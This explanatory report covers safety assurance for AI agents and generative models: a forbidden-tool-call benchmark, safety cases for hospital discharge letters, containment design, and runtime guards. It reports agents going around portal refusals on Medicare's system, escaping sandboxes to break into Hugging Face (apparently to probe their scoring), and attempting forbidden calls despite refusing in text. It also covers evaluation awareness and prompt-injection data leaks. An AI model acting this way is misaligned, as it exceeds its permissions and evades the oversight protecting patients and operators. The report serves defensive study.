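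| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety-reinforced | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging | Refused in text but attempted a forbidden call, safety-reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
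| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

The safety-reinforced instructions helped every model, but the six models still attempted forbidden calls in response to about 35% of the improper requests they received under those instructions. In 219 cases, about 5% of these requests, a model refused in text but also attempted a forbidden call. The other attempts, roughly six out of seven, came without a refusal. Nearly half of the 219 cases were in law, although models attempted fewer forbidden calls there than in most other domains. Refusals were least reliable under the tool-encouraging instructions, where GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases in which it refused.

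Some of the models' recorded reasoning suggests how this happens. In one infrastructure test, a Claude model identified the user's request as a jailbreak and wrote that it should not help bypass security. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools' access controls would decide whether the user was allowed to have them. The controls blocked the attempt, but a system designed to rely on the model's caution would not have.

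A model can avoid forbidden calls by not using tools, and under neutral instructions Claude made no calls in 74% of cases. When the models did use tools, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek's odd improvement under the tool-encouraging instructions also came mostly from making fewer calls. The mock tools returned everything they held, whereas a real database might have required a password. And because tool calls come before the final reply, a model may sometimes have fetched the records, identified the problem and then declined to pass them on. That is better than disclosing them, but a real export tool would already have produced the document.

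The benchmark does not measure prompt injection, because the improper requests came from users. A clinic could still adapt it for its own tests by replacing the mock tools with copies of the clinic's tools and scoring the calls in the same way. Running all 17,496 planned combinations cost only about $120.

### Two incidents in 2026

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Researchers normally use the portal for aggregate figures. The portal had refused some of the agent's requests, but Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent found a way around the refusals. The government had assumed that users could not bypass them.

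The direct harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The delay in discovering the incident is more troubling. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a retrospective review of billions of runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the event, it emailed the responsible agency through an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the access.

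In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had placed the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart from one another and restrict their internet access, but both restrictions failed. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). The attack, covered in OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

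No outside attacker directed the agents in the Hugging Face incident, and none of the accounts of the Medicare incident mentions one. In both cases the agents lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI builds into its public models, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a commercial product would do the same. They are better evidence about the external limits on the model, which should have held whatever the model did. OpenAI recognised what its agents had done only afterwards in both cases.

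### Models that recognise a test

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour at Hugging Face and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. The agents apparently took into account that they were being tested. Other models that do this might behave better in a test than in use.

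Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell a test from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, which means that, given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People scored 0.92, and chance is 0.5. Both the model and people were better at recognising tests in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

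The study measured whether models recognised they were being tested, not whether they then behaved differently, and its models are now well over a year old. Still, a clinic that tests an agent on obviously invented patients can't rule out that the agent has noticed. More realistic tests would help, and the clinic could also count forbidden tool calls during real work, when there is no test to recognise. In one part of the GAP benchmark, software silently logged rule violations without blocking anything, and no model behaved significantly differently than it did without logging. This is expected, since the models couldn't detect the logging, and it means a clinic can collect such data without disturbing what it measures. However, the logs would contain patients' details. Jenkins and colleagues point out that an agent in medicine has to leave a trail that investigators can follow, and that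 the trail then needs protecting.

### Limits outside the model

Operating systems run programs that nobody fully trusts. They keep each program away from other programs' files and check its requests before granting them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model in an agent the same way, as an untrusted component whose actions need permission from software outside it. This extends Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to trust the model as little as possible. The same safeguard applies whether a harmful action comes from an injected instruction, a mistake or a model pursuing the wrong goal, because the outside software only has to check the action.

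Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. The clinic's booking agent needs to read the current letter and the calendar, and to add one appointment for the patient the letter concerns. It does not need the full patient list or a way to email strangers. Without those permissions, the worst an instruction injected into a letter can cause is a wrong appointment. That is a nuisance and occasionally a danger, but it does not leak every patient's details.

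Some agents need both confidential information and a way to send messages. Information-flow control guards against leaks by labelling data according to where it came from and who may see it, then tracking the labels as the data moves. Software can label the hospital letter as untrusted and the patient's record as confidential, then stop anything confidential from leaving the clinic, even if the agent is allowed to use both the record and the email system.

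Neither measure works unless the software checks every action, including those that look harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but one was exempt by mistake. A security researcher showed that an injected instruction could make the agent use that command to leak secret keys from a programmer's computer.

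The checker also has to follow fixed rules. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a language model in this role denies 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. A fixed rule against emailing outside addresses gives the same result however the attacker words the request.

Microsoft combines probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, with deterministic ones, which rule out particular outcomes. The probabilistic defences include a classifier and spotlighting. In one form of spotlighting, software inserts a special character between all the words of an outside document, and the model is instructed not to obey anything written that way. As an example of a deterministic defence, after a researcher showed that Copilot could leak data through images in its answers, Microsoft blocked that route altogether. Microsoft says its designs do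 not depend on stopping every injection. In separate guidance, it advises organisations to assume that injections are inevitable and to plan to contain them.

*Mind the GAP* reports a small test of containment, in which fixed rules blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. With the rules on, fewer replies disclosed personal data. Under neutral instructions, the drop ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as they did without the rules, although the test could have missed a change smaller than about 10 points. A clinic that switched off the rules would therefore lose the protection.

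The broader case for these measures rests mostly on hindsight. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven real attacks on agents, finds that in all of them information flowed somewhere it should not have, and argues that the established principles could have prevented them. That is plausible, but nobody reran the attacks against agents built on those principles, and the paper does not measure how much useful work such agents would still do.

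### What the limits cost

Agents are attractive because nobody has to plan each step, but strict limits on what they can do reduce that benefit. Suppose the booking agent reads a letter that refers to an earlier scan, which a good assistant would look up before choosing a date. If the clinic had not foreseen this, the agent would lack permission and would have to stop or ask. The clinic could instead expand the agent's permissions during the task, but by then the agent has read text that an attacker may have written, and that text could influence what it asks for. Clearing the agent's memory before granting new permissions is safer, but the agent then loses what it has learned.

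Information-flow control has a similar drawback. Nobody can yet tell which parts of a model's input influenced which parts of its output, so the software has to give each output the labels of everything the model read. After an hour's work, nearly everything the agent writes may count as both untrusted and confidential. A strict rule would stop it from telling a patient that the appointment is on Tuesday. The clinic could make an exception for dates and times sent to the patient's registered address, but each exception adds another possible route for an attack.

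The remaining option is to ask a person to approve the action. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This works well for one email. If an agent asks for approval forty times a day, staff may approve the requests without reading them, much as Penda's clinicians might have ignored a flood of alerts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the weaknesses a design must allow for, including users who approve requests they don't understand and administrators who set the rules too loosely.

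Two experimental designs, CaMeL and FIDES, try to retain more of the agent's usefulness. The model writes its plan as code, and ordinary software can analyse where the plan would send data. CaMeL runs the plan through an interpreter that enforces the policy. Christodorescu and colleagues note that this depends on tools with clear meanings. Software can easily check "Add an appointment for this patient" against a rule, but not a mouse click at a certain point on the screen.

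### What remains unsolved

Fixed software can enforce a rule only if someone has written it precisely. Clinics and regulators write rules such as "do not share sensitive data", and no formal language can capture everything "sensitive" means in every context. A blood type may be harmless in one message and revealing in another. Developers can ask a language model to translate the rule into code, but then the protection depends on an unverified translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem, along with tracking information through a model and provably separating instructions from data.

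The Hugging Face incident raises the harder objection that a capable enough agent will find a gap in any containment. The paper replies that the incident does not show containment to be impossible, because the containment there did not cover all the shared services and indirect routes to the internet. This is fair but only partly reassuring, since OpenAI employs many capable engineers and still missed these routes, and a hospital with one part-time safety officer is unlikely to do better on its own. However, the hospital would have much less to check if its agent had a narrow task, such as booking appointments.

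Limits set outside the agent also don't ensure that a permitted action is right. If an agent may update a patient's list of medicines, a rule can confine it to the correct patient and field. The clinic could add a maximum dose for each drug, much as runtime guards keep machinery within set bounds, but a wrong dose below the maximum would still pass.

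## Safety cases for a generative model in one use

Limiting what a model can do still leaves some risk, and a hospital has to decide whether to accept it. A safety case records the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. The definition comes from a British defence standard, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI.

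### Where safety cases come from

The UK nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Regulators began to set goals and require each operator to show how it would meet them, instead of checking compliance with detailed rules. They reasoned that operators know their own plant best and that detailed rules fall behind in a fast-changing industry. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham crash of 1988. High-rise housing is the latest sector to adopt safety cases, after the 2017 fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people.

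Generative AI changes faster than any of these industries, so setting goals seems more promising than writing detailed rules. But the operator then argues for the safety of its own system, and the argument can become mere paperwork, which safety engineers call "paper safety". A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan warned of this danger. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries adopt them mainly because they look sensible. Better evidence would be hard to get, because an industry that introduces safety cases after a disaster usually changes its inspections and training as well.

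### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that someone has to justify, such as that a syringe pump never exceeds the prescribed rate by more than 5%. The context is the setting in which the claim applies, such as an adult ward with trained nurses and a fixed list of drugs. Evidence consists of results and records, such as the log of 500 test runs. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For the pump, the argument might be that only the motor, the software or the settings can cause an overdose, and that tests or design rules cover each of them. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. For example, a nurse might type 50 instead of 5.0, and the pump would accurately deliver ten times the prescribed rate.

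The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, distinguish what a test measured from the useful claim someone wants to draw from it. The log records that the pump stayed within 5% in 500 laboratory runs. That it will do so on a ward, with an old battery, is a separate claim, and the case has to include a reason to infer it from the laboratory result. The security company NCC Group (2026) puts the question this way in its slides: "How dependable is your claim about the dependability of your system?"

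Bloomfield and Rushby want the writers of a safety case to include defeaters, which are doubts about any part of the case. Before approval, the writers must refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file, so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the writers answered it.

### The BIG argument

A safety case for an AI system has to connect very different questions, from who benefits to how the developers chose the training data. Habli and colleagues at the University of York propose an overall structure called the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case lets a reader trace a social or clinical concern down to a technical test. A grounded case follows established safety practice, such as starting from hazards. The structure combines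 three existing methods, which *The BIG Argument* lists.

The top level uses Principles-based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE). Its main claim is that everyone affected gets an equitable share of the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on their autonomy. This rules out an arrangement in which one group bears only risk. For example, a tool that drafts hospital letters saves doctors time, but patients who speak through an interpreter might get worse letters.

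Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole system in its setting. Engineers describe the setting, identify hazards and turn them into requirements. Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must identify 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures and report a fire within three hours of its start. Another is that false alarms tie up fire crews, so the system may raise no more than 52 a month, the average for the existing service. Comparing a system with an existing service is useful when nobody can say what error rate would be acceptable in itself.

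The description of the setting has to match how people really work. In intensive care, standard procedure requires nurses to have a written prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, a doctor may tell them to give the drug before the prescription is written. Software that required an electronic prescription first could delay treatment.

The third method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), carries the system's safety requirements into the model's data, training, testing and deployment. The York team applied it to a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden large changes in dose can cause serious harm. The original model recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The researchers gave the model information about the relative change in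 dose and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0).

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grows with the size of larger changes, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, large changes fell to 8% of cases. That is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, so the engineers responsible for the whole system would have to decide whether to accept it or add another safeguard, such as a limit in the pump.

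The structure covers general-purpose models in a separate part because their developers do not know the final use. Habli and colleagues see an urgent need for case studies of actual AI systems. Until more exist, it will be hard to tell whether an ordinary hospital could manage the full structure.

### Guardrails and layers of protection

Developers often call the restrictions on a model "guardrails". York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy discussed the growing use of this word in a white paper around January 2025, and prefers a hierarchy of controls with layers of protection. Such a hierarchy puts removing a hazard ahead of limiting the harm once something has gone wrong. "Guardrail" can mean anything from a sentence in the prompt to a fixed limit on dose, and it doesn't identify the hazard the measure addresses. The word also draws attention to the model, although Habli and colleagues stress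 that a language model's technical safeguards are only some of the controls a system needs.

In a hierarchy of controls, the best option is to remove the hazard. If that is impossible, engineers try to replace the dangerous part with something safer or, failing that, put a barrier around it. Procedures and training rank lower because they depend on people doing the right thing every time. Protective equipment, which only limits the injury, comes last. Most organisations that introduce a language model start near the bottom of the hierarchy, by telling staff to check what it writes.

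Layers of protection are several safeguards against the same hazard, and they help most when they fail for different reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby advise surrounding a model with simpler components. They criticise AI companies' safety frameworks for relying on adjustments to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. It now also monitors its frontier models in most settings.

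### An example: hospital discharge letters

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's GP what happened in hospital and what to do next. The hospital and its figures are invented. In England, the safety case would be part of the hospital's DCB0160 documents.

The context is the hospital's adult medical wards, which send 1,000 letters a month. The model, in one fixed version, drafts each letter from the patient's electronic record, and the doctor who discharges the patient checks and signs it. The case does not cover children or maternity patients. The top claim is that drafting letters this way on these wards is acceptably safe, meaning that the signed letters meet three targets.

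| Hazard | Main safeguard | Target for signed letters |
|---|---|---|
| The GP prescribes the wrong medicine or dose because the letter is wrong | Software copies the medicines list from the prescribing system, and the model may not write about medicines | At most 1 letter in 1,000 differs from the discharge prescription |
| Nobody arranges a test or appointment because the letter leaves it out | Software lists outstanding tests and referrals beside the draft, and the doctor marks each as included or no longer needed | At most 2% of necessary follow-up actions are missing |
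| A false diagnosis enters the GP's records | The model must cite an entry in the record for each diagnosis, and software blocks signing if the entry does not exist | At most 1 letter in 1,000 gives a diagnosis that the record does not support |

The hospital should also audit old letters that doctors wrote without the model. If 20 in 1,000 had a wrong medicine, a model that made this error in two in 1,000 would miss the target but still make a tenth as many errors as the doctors.

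The first safeguard is the strongest because it comes closest to removing the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar point about the fear that a nuclear power station could explode like a bomb. An argument that the core contains too little fissile material is much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. Here, the model does not write the list of medicines, so it cannot put a wrong dose in it. It could still mention a medicine elsewhere in the letter, so software rejects any draft whose text contains a name from the hospital's drug dictionary. The drawbacks are that doctors must explain changes in medication themselves and that a misspelt name might get through.

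To test the first and third targets, the hospital runs a three-month pilot in which a second clinician checks every signed letter before it goes out, so it can count errors without exposing patients to them. If none of the 3,000 letters contains either kind of error, the hospital can be 95% confident of meeting each target. At ten minutes a letter, the checks take 500 hours. The hospital also tests the copying software in the conventional way, including cases where a doctor changes a dose after the model has written the draft.

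For the second target, two clinicians read the records of 500 patients and list the necessary follow-up before seeing the letters. If they list 1,000 actions, the hospital can accept at most 12 omissions, because with 13 the 95% upper bound on the omission rate would exceed 2%. The hospital would need more letters if omissions tended to occur together.

Some necessary follow-up appears only in the free text of the record, where a list of outstanding orders would miss it. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that marks possible omissions and unsupported claims in a finished medical summary. It is calibrated so that users can control how many errors it misses, but the calibration holds only for documents like those used to set it. Doctors have the most to review when the summary heavily compresses a long source. A one-page letter about a three-week stay does this, so the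 pilot should also measure how many warnings each doctor has to deal with.

The reviewers then record two defeaters.

1. Doctors may stop reading the drafts carefully once the tool seems reliable. The pilot cannot refute this, because people tend to be careful when they know that a colleague will check their work. The hospital therefore keeps planting errors in dummy patients' letters after the pilot, including at the busiest times.
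2. The hospital record may be wrong. All three safeguards compare the letter with the record, so a mistake in the record gets past all of them. If a doctor stops a blood thinner before a procedure and forgets to restart it, the letter will faithfully leave it out.

To refute the second defeater, pharmacists could check a sample of prescriptions with the patients. The hospital could also narrow the claim to cover only errors the letters add to those in the record. The narrower claim would be honest but less reassuring, and a named manager would have to accept the remaining risk. Under UK safety law, an organisation should reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Pharmacists might therefore have to call patients on blood thinners, but not every patient.

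After approval, a clinician audits 300 randomly chosen letters a month, which takes about 50 hours. If three or more of the 900 letters audited in a quarter contain a wrong medicine or dose, the hospital withdraws approval and doctors go back to writing the letters themselves. A tool that only just meets the target, with one error in 1,000 letters, would reach this limit in about 6% of quarters. A tool with five times that error rate would reach it in about 83%. The hospital should agree on the rule before the tool goes into use, while nobody depends on it.

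Bloomfield and Rushby advise asking how much harm a bad decision could do before anyone notices, and whether recovery is possible. At five errors in 1,000 letters, about 15 wrong letters would go out in a quarter, and the audit would find only four or five of them. If the hospital had kept the drafts and the prescriptions, it could search for the rest and phone the GPs, but some patients might already have taken the wrong dose.

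### Cases about capabilities and cases about uses

The developers of the most advanced models have also begun to write safety cases, but for a different claim. Habli and colleagues describe an influential 2024 framework by Clymer and others. Under this framework, a developer would argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it from causing one, that it behaves in a trustworthy way, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. McDermid and colleagues' distinction between upstream and downstream safety applies here too.

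| | Developer's case about capabilities | Safety engineer's case about a use |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model will not cause a catastrophe | This use, in this setting, is acceptably safe |
| Harm that counts | Mass casualties or enormous economic damage | Injury to one patient |
| Main evidence | Capability evaluations and red teaming | Hazard analysis, tests in the setting, operating records |
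| Who can write it | The developer | The organisation using the system, with the developer's help |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, likewise deals with catastrophic and systemic risks. A discharge letter that led to one patient's death would fall far below the *Preparedness Framework*'s threshold, though OpenAI says its wider safety work covers lesser harms too. If 1,000 hospitals used the same model and each had one such death a year, 1,000 patients would die each year without any single event that looked like a catastrophe.

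The two kinds of case depend on each other. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any use. A model that did this could make the hospital's pilot worthless, and the hospital has little chance of detecting it alone.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, accuse developers of using the term "safety case" while leaving out most of the method. Developers justify the approach by its record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this record does not support developers who omit the techniques those industries use.

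Feakins and colleagues mainly object that the developers' argument usually starts after the model is finished, and amounts to saying that tests found nothing bad enough to stop its release. Engineers make aircraft safe by reducing the risks at every stage of design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also found a published example that used evidence as direct support for the claim that a model posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two. They also ask when a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard, if only thousands of deaths count as harm.

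These are good criticisms of the method, but their own alternative is an illustrative diagram covering two hazardous events. They admit that many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work for such complex models. They also note that frontier AI lacks the industry standards that engineers in other fields derive their requirements from. This may change, since thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

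OpenAI has since moved the argument to an earlier stage, training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, another member of the team writes a dissent report looking for holes in the case, and each senior reviewer can veto the run. The article also says that training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

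In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also proposed requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. The thresholds would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' results, but outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limits.

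These proposals address part of the criticism because they include training in the safety case. But they concern the model rather than a particular use of it, so even if OpenAI followed all of them, the hospital would still have to find out whether its discharge letters leave out blood tests.

### Confirmation bias and weak evidence

People who write a safety case usually want approval, so they may look for evidence that supports it and stop when they have enough. Feakins and colleagues cite an AI safety researcher, Greenblatt, who argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in assurance, but they try to correct for them within the safety case. Besides defeaters, they recommend counter-cases, which argue the opposite claim.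 At the hospital, someone outside the project would try to show that the letters are unsafe. OpenAI's dissent report is similar, though a dissenter who works on the same team may hesitate to stop a colleague's project.

They also ask how much each piece of evidence should change a reviewer's mind. Suppose reviewers think it equally likely that the tool gets medicines wrong in one letter in 1,000, which meets the target, or in five, which does not. A test of 200 letters would find no errors 82% of the time in the first case and 37% of the time in the second. A clean result therefore raises the probability that the tool meets the target from 50% to

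0.82 / (0.82 + 0.37) ≈ 69%.

A clean result on 1,000 letters would raise it to about 98%. A survey of whether doctors like the tool might come out the same either way, in which case it would add nothing.

Another objection is that the evidence is too weak for the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby write that red teaming, random testing and similar methods give "very low confidence". They consider an argument finished only when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the conclusion, and no case about a language model's writing is likely to meet that standard. For the discharge letters, a pilot can at least test the targets directly, but its results may not hold if next winter's patients and doctors differ from those in the pilot. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, suggest that combining extended methods may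 reduce the gap between AI and conventional systems, but they do not claim that this would close the gap.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose changing the design so that the safety argument depends less on the model. The copied medicines list is an example. No similar change is available for omissions in free text, because a simple program cannot tell which sentence of a long record matters to the GP. For those omissions, the safety case depends on the doctor and on measurements, and the people writing it should admit this.

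### A model the hospital cannot inspect

Most hospitals would use a closed model, which they reach over the internet and cannot inspect. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) is written for engineers in this position, whose established methods may not extend to such complex components. After finding dangerous doses, the York team could change how it trained its sepsis model, but a hospital that finds dangerous behaviour in a closed model can only change the system around it, ask the supplier for help or choose another model. For the discharge letters, the work that AMLAS requires would divide roughly as follows.

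| Stage | What the hospital can provide | What it needs from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and safety requirements | Hazards, targets and a description of the wards | Intended uses and known limits |
| Data | Checks on the records it gives the model | Sources and coverage of the training data |
| Training | Nothing | Methods, and the failures they aimed to prevent |
| Verification | Tests on its own patients' records | Internal test results, including bad ones |
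| Deployment | Monitoring on the wards | Notice of changes and access to the old version |

Suppliers are unlikely to hand over everything in the right-hand column, and few hospitals could evaluate it if they did. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that evaluators accompany a long assurance case with a short statement telling users why the system is safe, in what environment, and how to use it. They also want developers to study representative uses in detail, so that the developers' general claims about a model are more useful to people who build on it. For example, a supplier could test how often its model leaves out follow-up when it summarises long records. The hospital would still need its own pilot, but it would know where to look for problems.

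An open-weight model would prevent unannounced changes, because the hospital could keep the same version for as long as it wanted. But the weights would be no easier to understand, and the hospital would have to run and secure the model itself. With a closed model, the contract matters as much as the tests, because the hospital's approval covers one version and a new one needs another three-month pilot before it can replace the old one. If the supplier gives only one month's notice of a change, doctors will have to write the letters themselves for at least two months, or the hospital will have to send out drafts from a version it has not finished testing.

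## Industrial control, aviation and formal guarantees

A doctor can take a few minutes to read a discharge letter before signing it, but a pump or an aircraft may respond to a command within a second, and the damage may be complete before anyone has looked at what the model did. Engineers in these fields have two main ways of dealing with a model that nobody fully understands. They can keep it out of safety decisions, or they can let it propose actions and constrain it with a system simple enough to verify.

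### Keeping language models out of plant safety

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as the valves in a water treatment plant or the breakers in a power grid. On 3 December 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2025) announced joint guidance on using AI in these systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate led the work. Their partners included agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

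CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It expresses doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and warns that a reading invented by AI could lead operators to run equipment in an unsafe state.

Other limits apply to AI of every kind. Operators of operational technology (OT) should "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". If AI changes control settings, they should define safe operating bounds and the points at which a person steps in, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. Every process that uses AI also needs a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, and operators should set the threshold for switching back in advance.

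Industrial engineers commonly divide a plant's computers into levels, from sensors and valves at level 0 to the company's business network at levels 4 and 5. The agencies expect predictive machine learning, such as a model that spots early signs of a failing generator, mostly at levels 0 to 3. They expect language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data exported from the plant. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out without giving the AI system persistent access to the plant's systems. A language model could then draft a maintenance schedule from a copy of a pump's records, but it would have no direct way to control the pump, even if the records contained a hidden instruction to do so.

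It could still affect safety indirectly, through people. An operator who reads a model's summary of the night's alarms and decides not to inspect a valve has made a safety decision based partly on the model's output. The agencies recommend checking AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the operator's own senses, and making sure operators can still run the plant by hand.

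They also advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a tool checks 200 generators every day and warns of 18 of the 20 failures that occur in a year. If 0.5% of its checks raise a false alarm, operators will receive about 365 false alarms a year, and only one alarm in 21 will be real.

To keep AI out, operators also need to know which devices contain it. Some suppliers now build it into control devices, so the agencies suggest contracts that require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off. All of the agencies' guidance is voluntary. They add that current international standards for AI mostly address ordinary IT systems, so plant operators have little else to follow.

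### What the European aviation regulator will consider

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has started with the kinds of machine learning that are easiest to assess. Its rulemaking on AI, set out in the terms of reference *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, builds on the agency's guidance for "Level 1" and "Level 2" machine learning. EASA describes Level 1 applications as enhancing human capabilities. At Level 2, people and AI work as a team.

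EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal includes guidance on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA will later extend the framework to reinforcement learning and to knowledge-based, hybrid and generative systems. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

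A manufacturer could not use the first proposal to justify putting a generative model in a cockpit, though the proposal does not ban such models. Starting with supervised models makes sense because their answers are easier to check. If a supervised model finds the runway in a camera image, testers can mark each answer right or wrong against a labelled photograph, but they have no comparable reference for everything a language model might tell a pilot.

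The guidance for plants mainly restricts what a language model may do, so using one to draft maintenance schedules is acceptable. EASA's proposal instead divides AI by how the model learns and how much it does on its own.

### A guard that checks each action

A runtime guard is a simple, verified component that checks every action a model proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. Engineers define a safe envelope, the range of conditions from which the guard can still prevent harm. A backup controller, usually conventional software, takes over when the guard rejects an action.

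Suppose a water company wants a generative model to propose pump speeds, because the model can take account of weather forecasts, electricity prices and engineers' notes. The pressure in the water main must never exceed 10 bar. The model proposes a speed once a minute, and the guard calculates the highest pressure that the speed could cause if every valve beyond the pump were closed:

*P* = 2 + 6 × (*n* / 1500)².

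Here *n* is the speed in revolutions per minute (rpm). The water arrives at 2 bar, and the pump adds up to 6 bar at 1,500 rpm. The engineers set the guard to accept nothing above 9.5 bar, since the formula may be slightly wrong. If the model proposes 1,600 rpm, the formula gives 8.8 bar and the guard accepts the proposal. At 1,800 rpm it gives 10.6 bar, so the guard rejects the proposal and the backup controller chooses the speed.

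The guard also reads a pressure gauge every second. It can't wait for 10 bar, because the pressure may rise by 0.2 bar a second and the pump takes two seconds to slow down. With up to a second between readings, the pressure could rise by 0.6 bar before the pump responds. The gauge may also read 0.1 bar too low. The guard therefore has to hand over to the backup controller at

10 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 9.3 bar.

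The second check can catch mistakes in the first. If another pump upstream raised the incoming pressure to 3 bar, a speed of 1,600 rpm could produce 9.8 bar, although the formula would still give 8.8. The guard would accept the speed, then take over when the gauge reached 9.3 bar.

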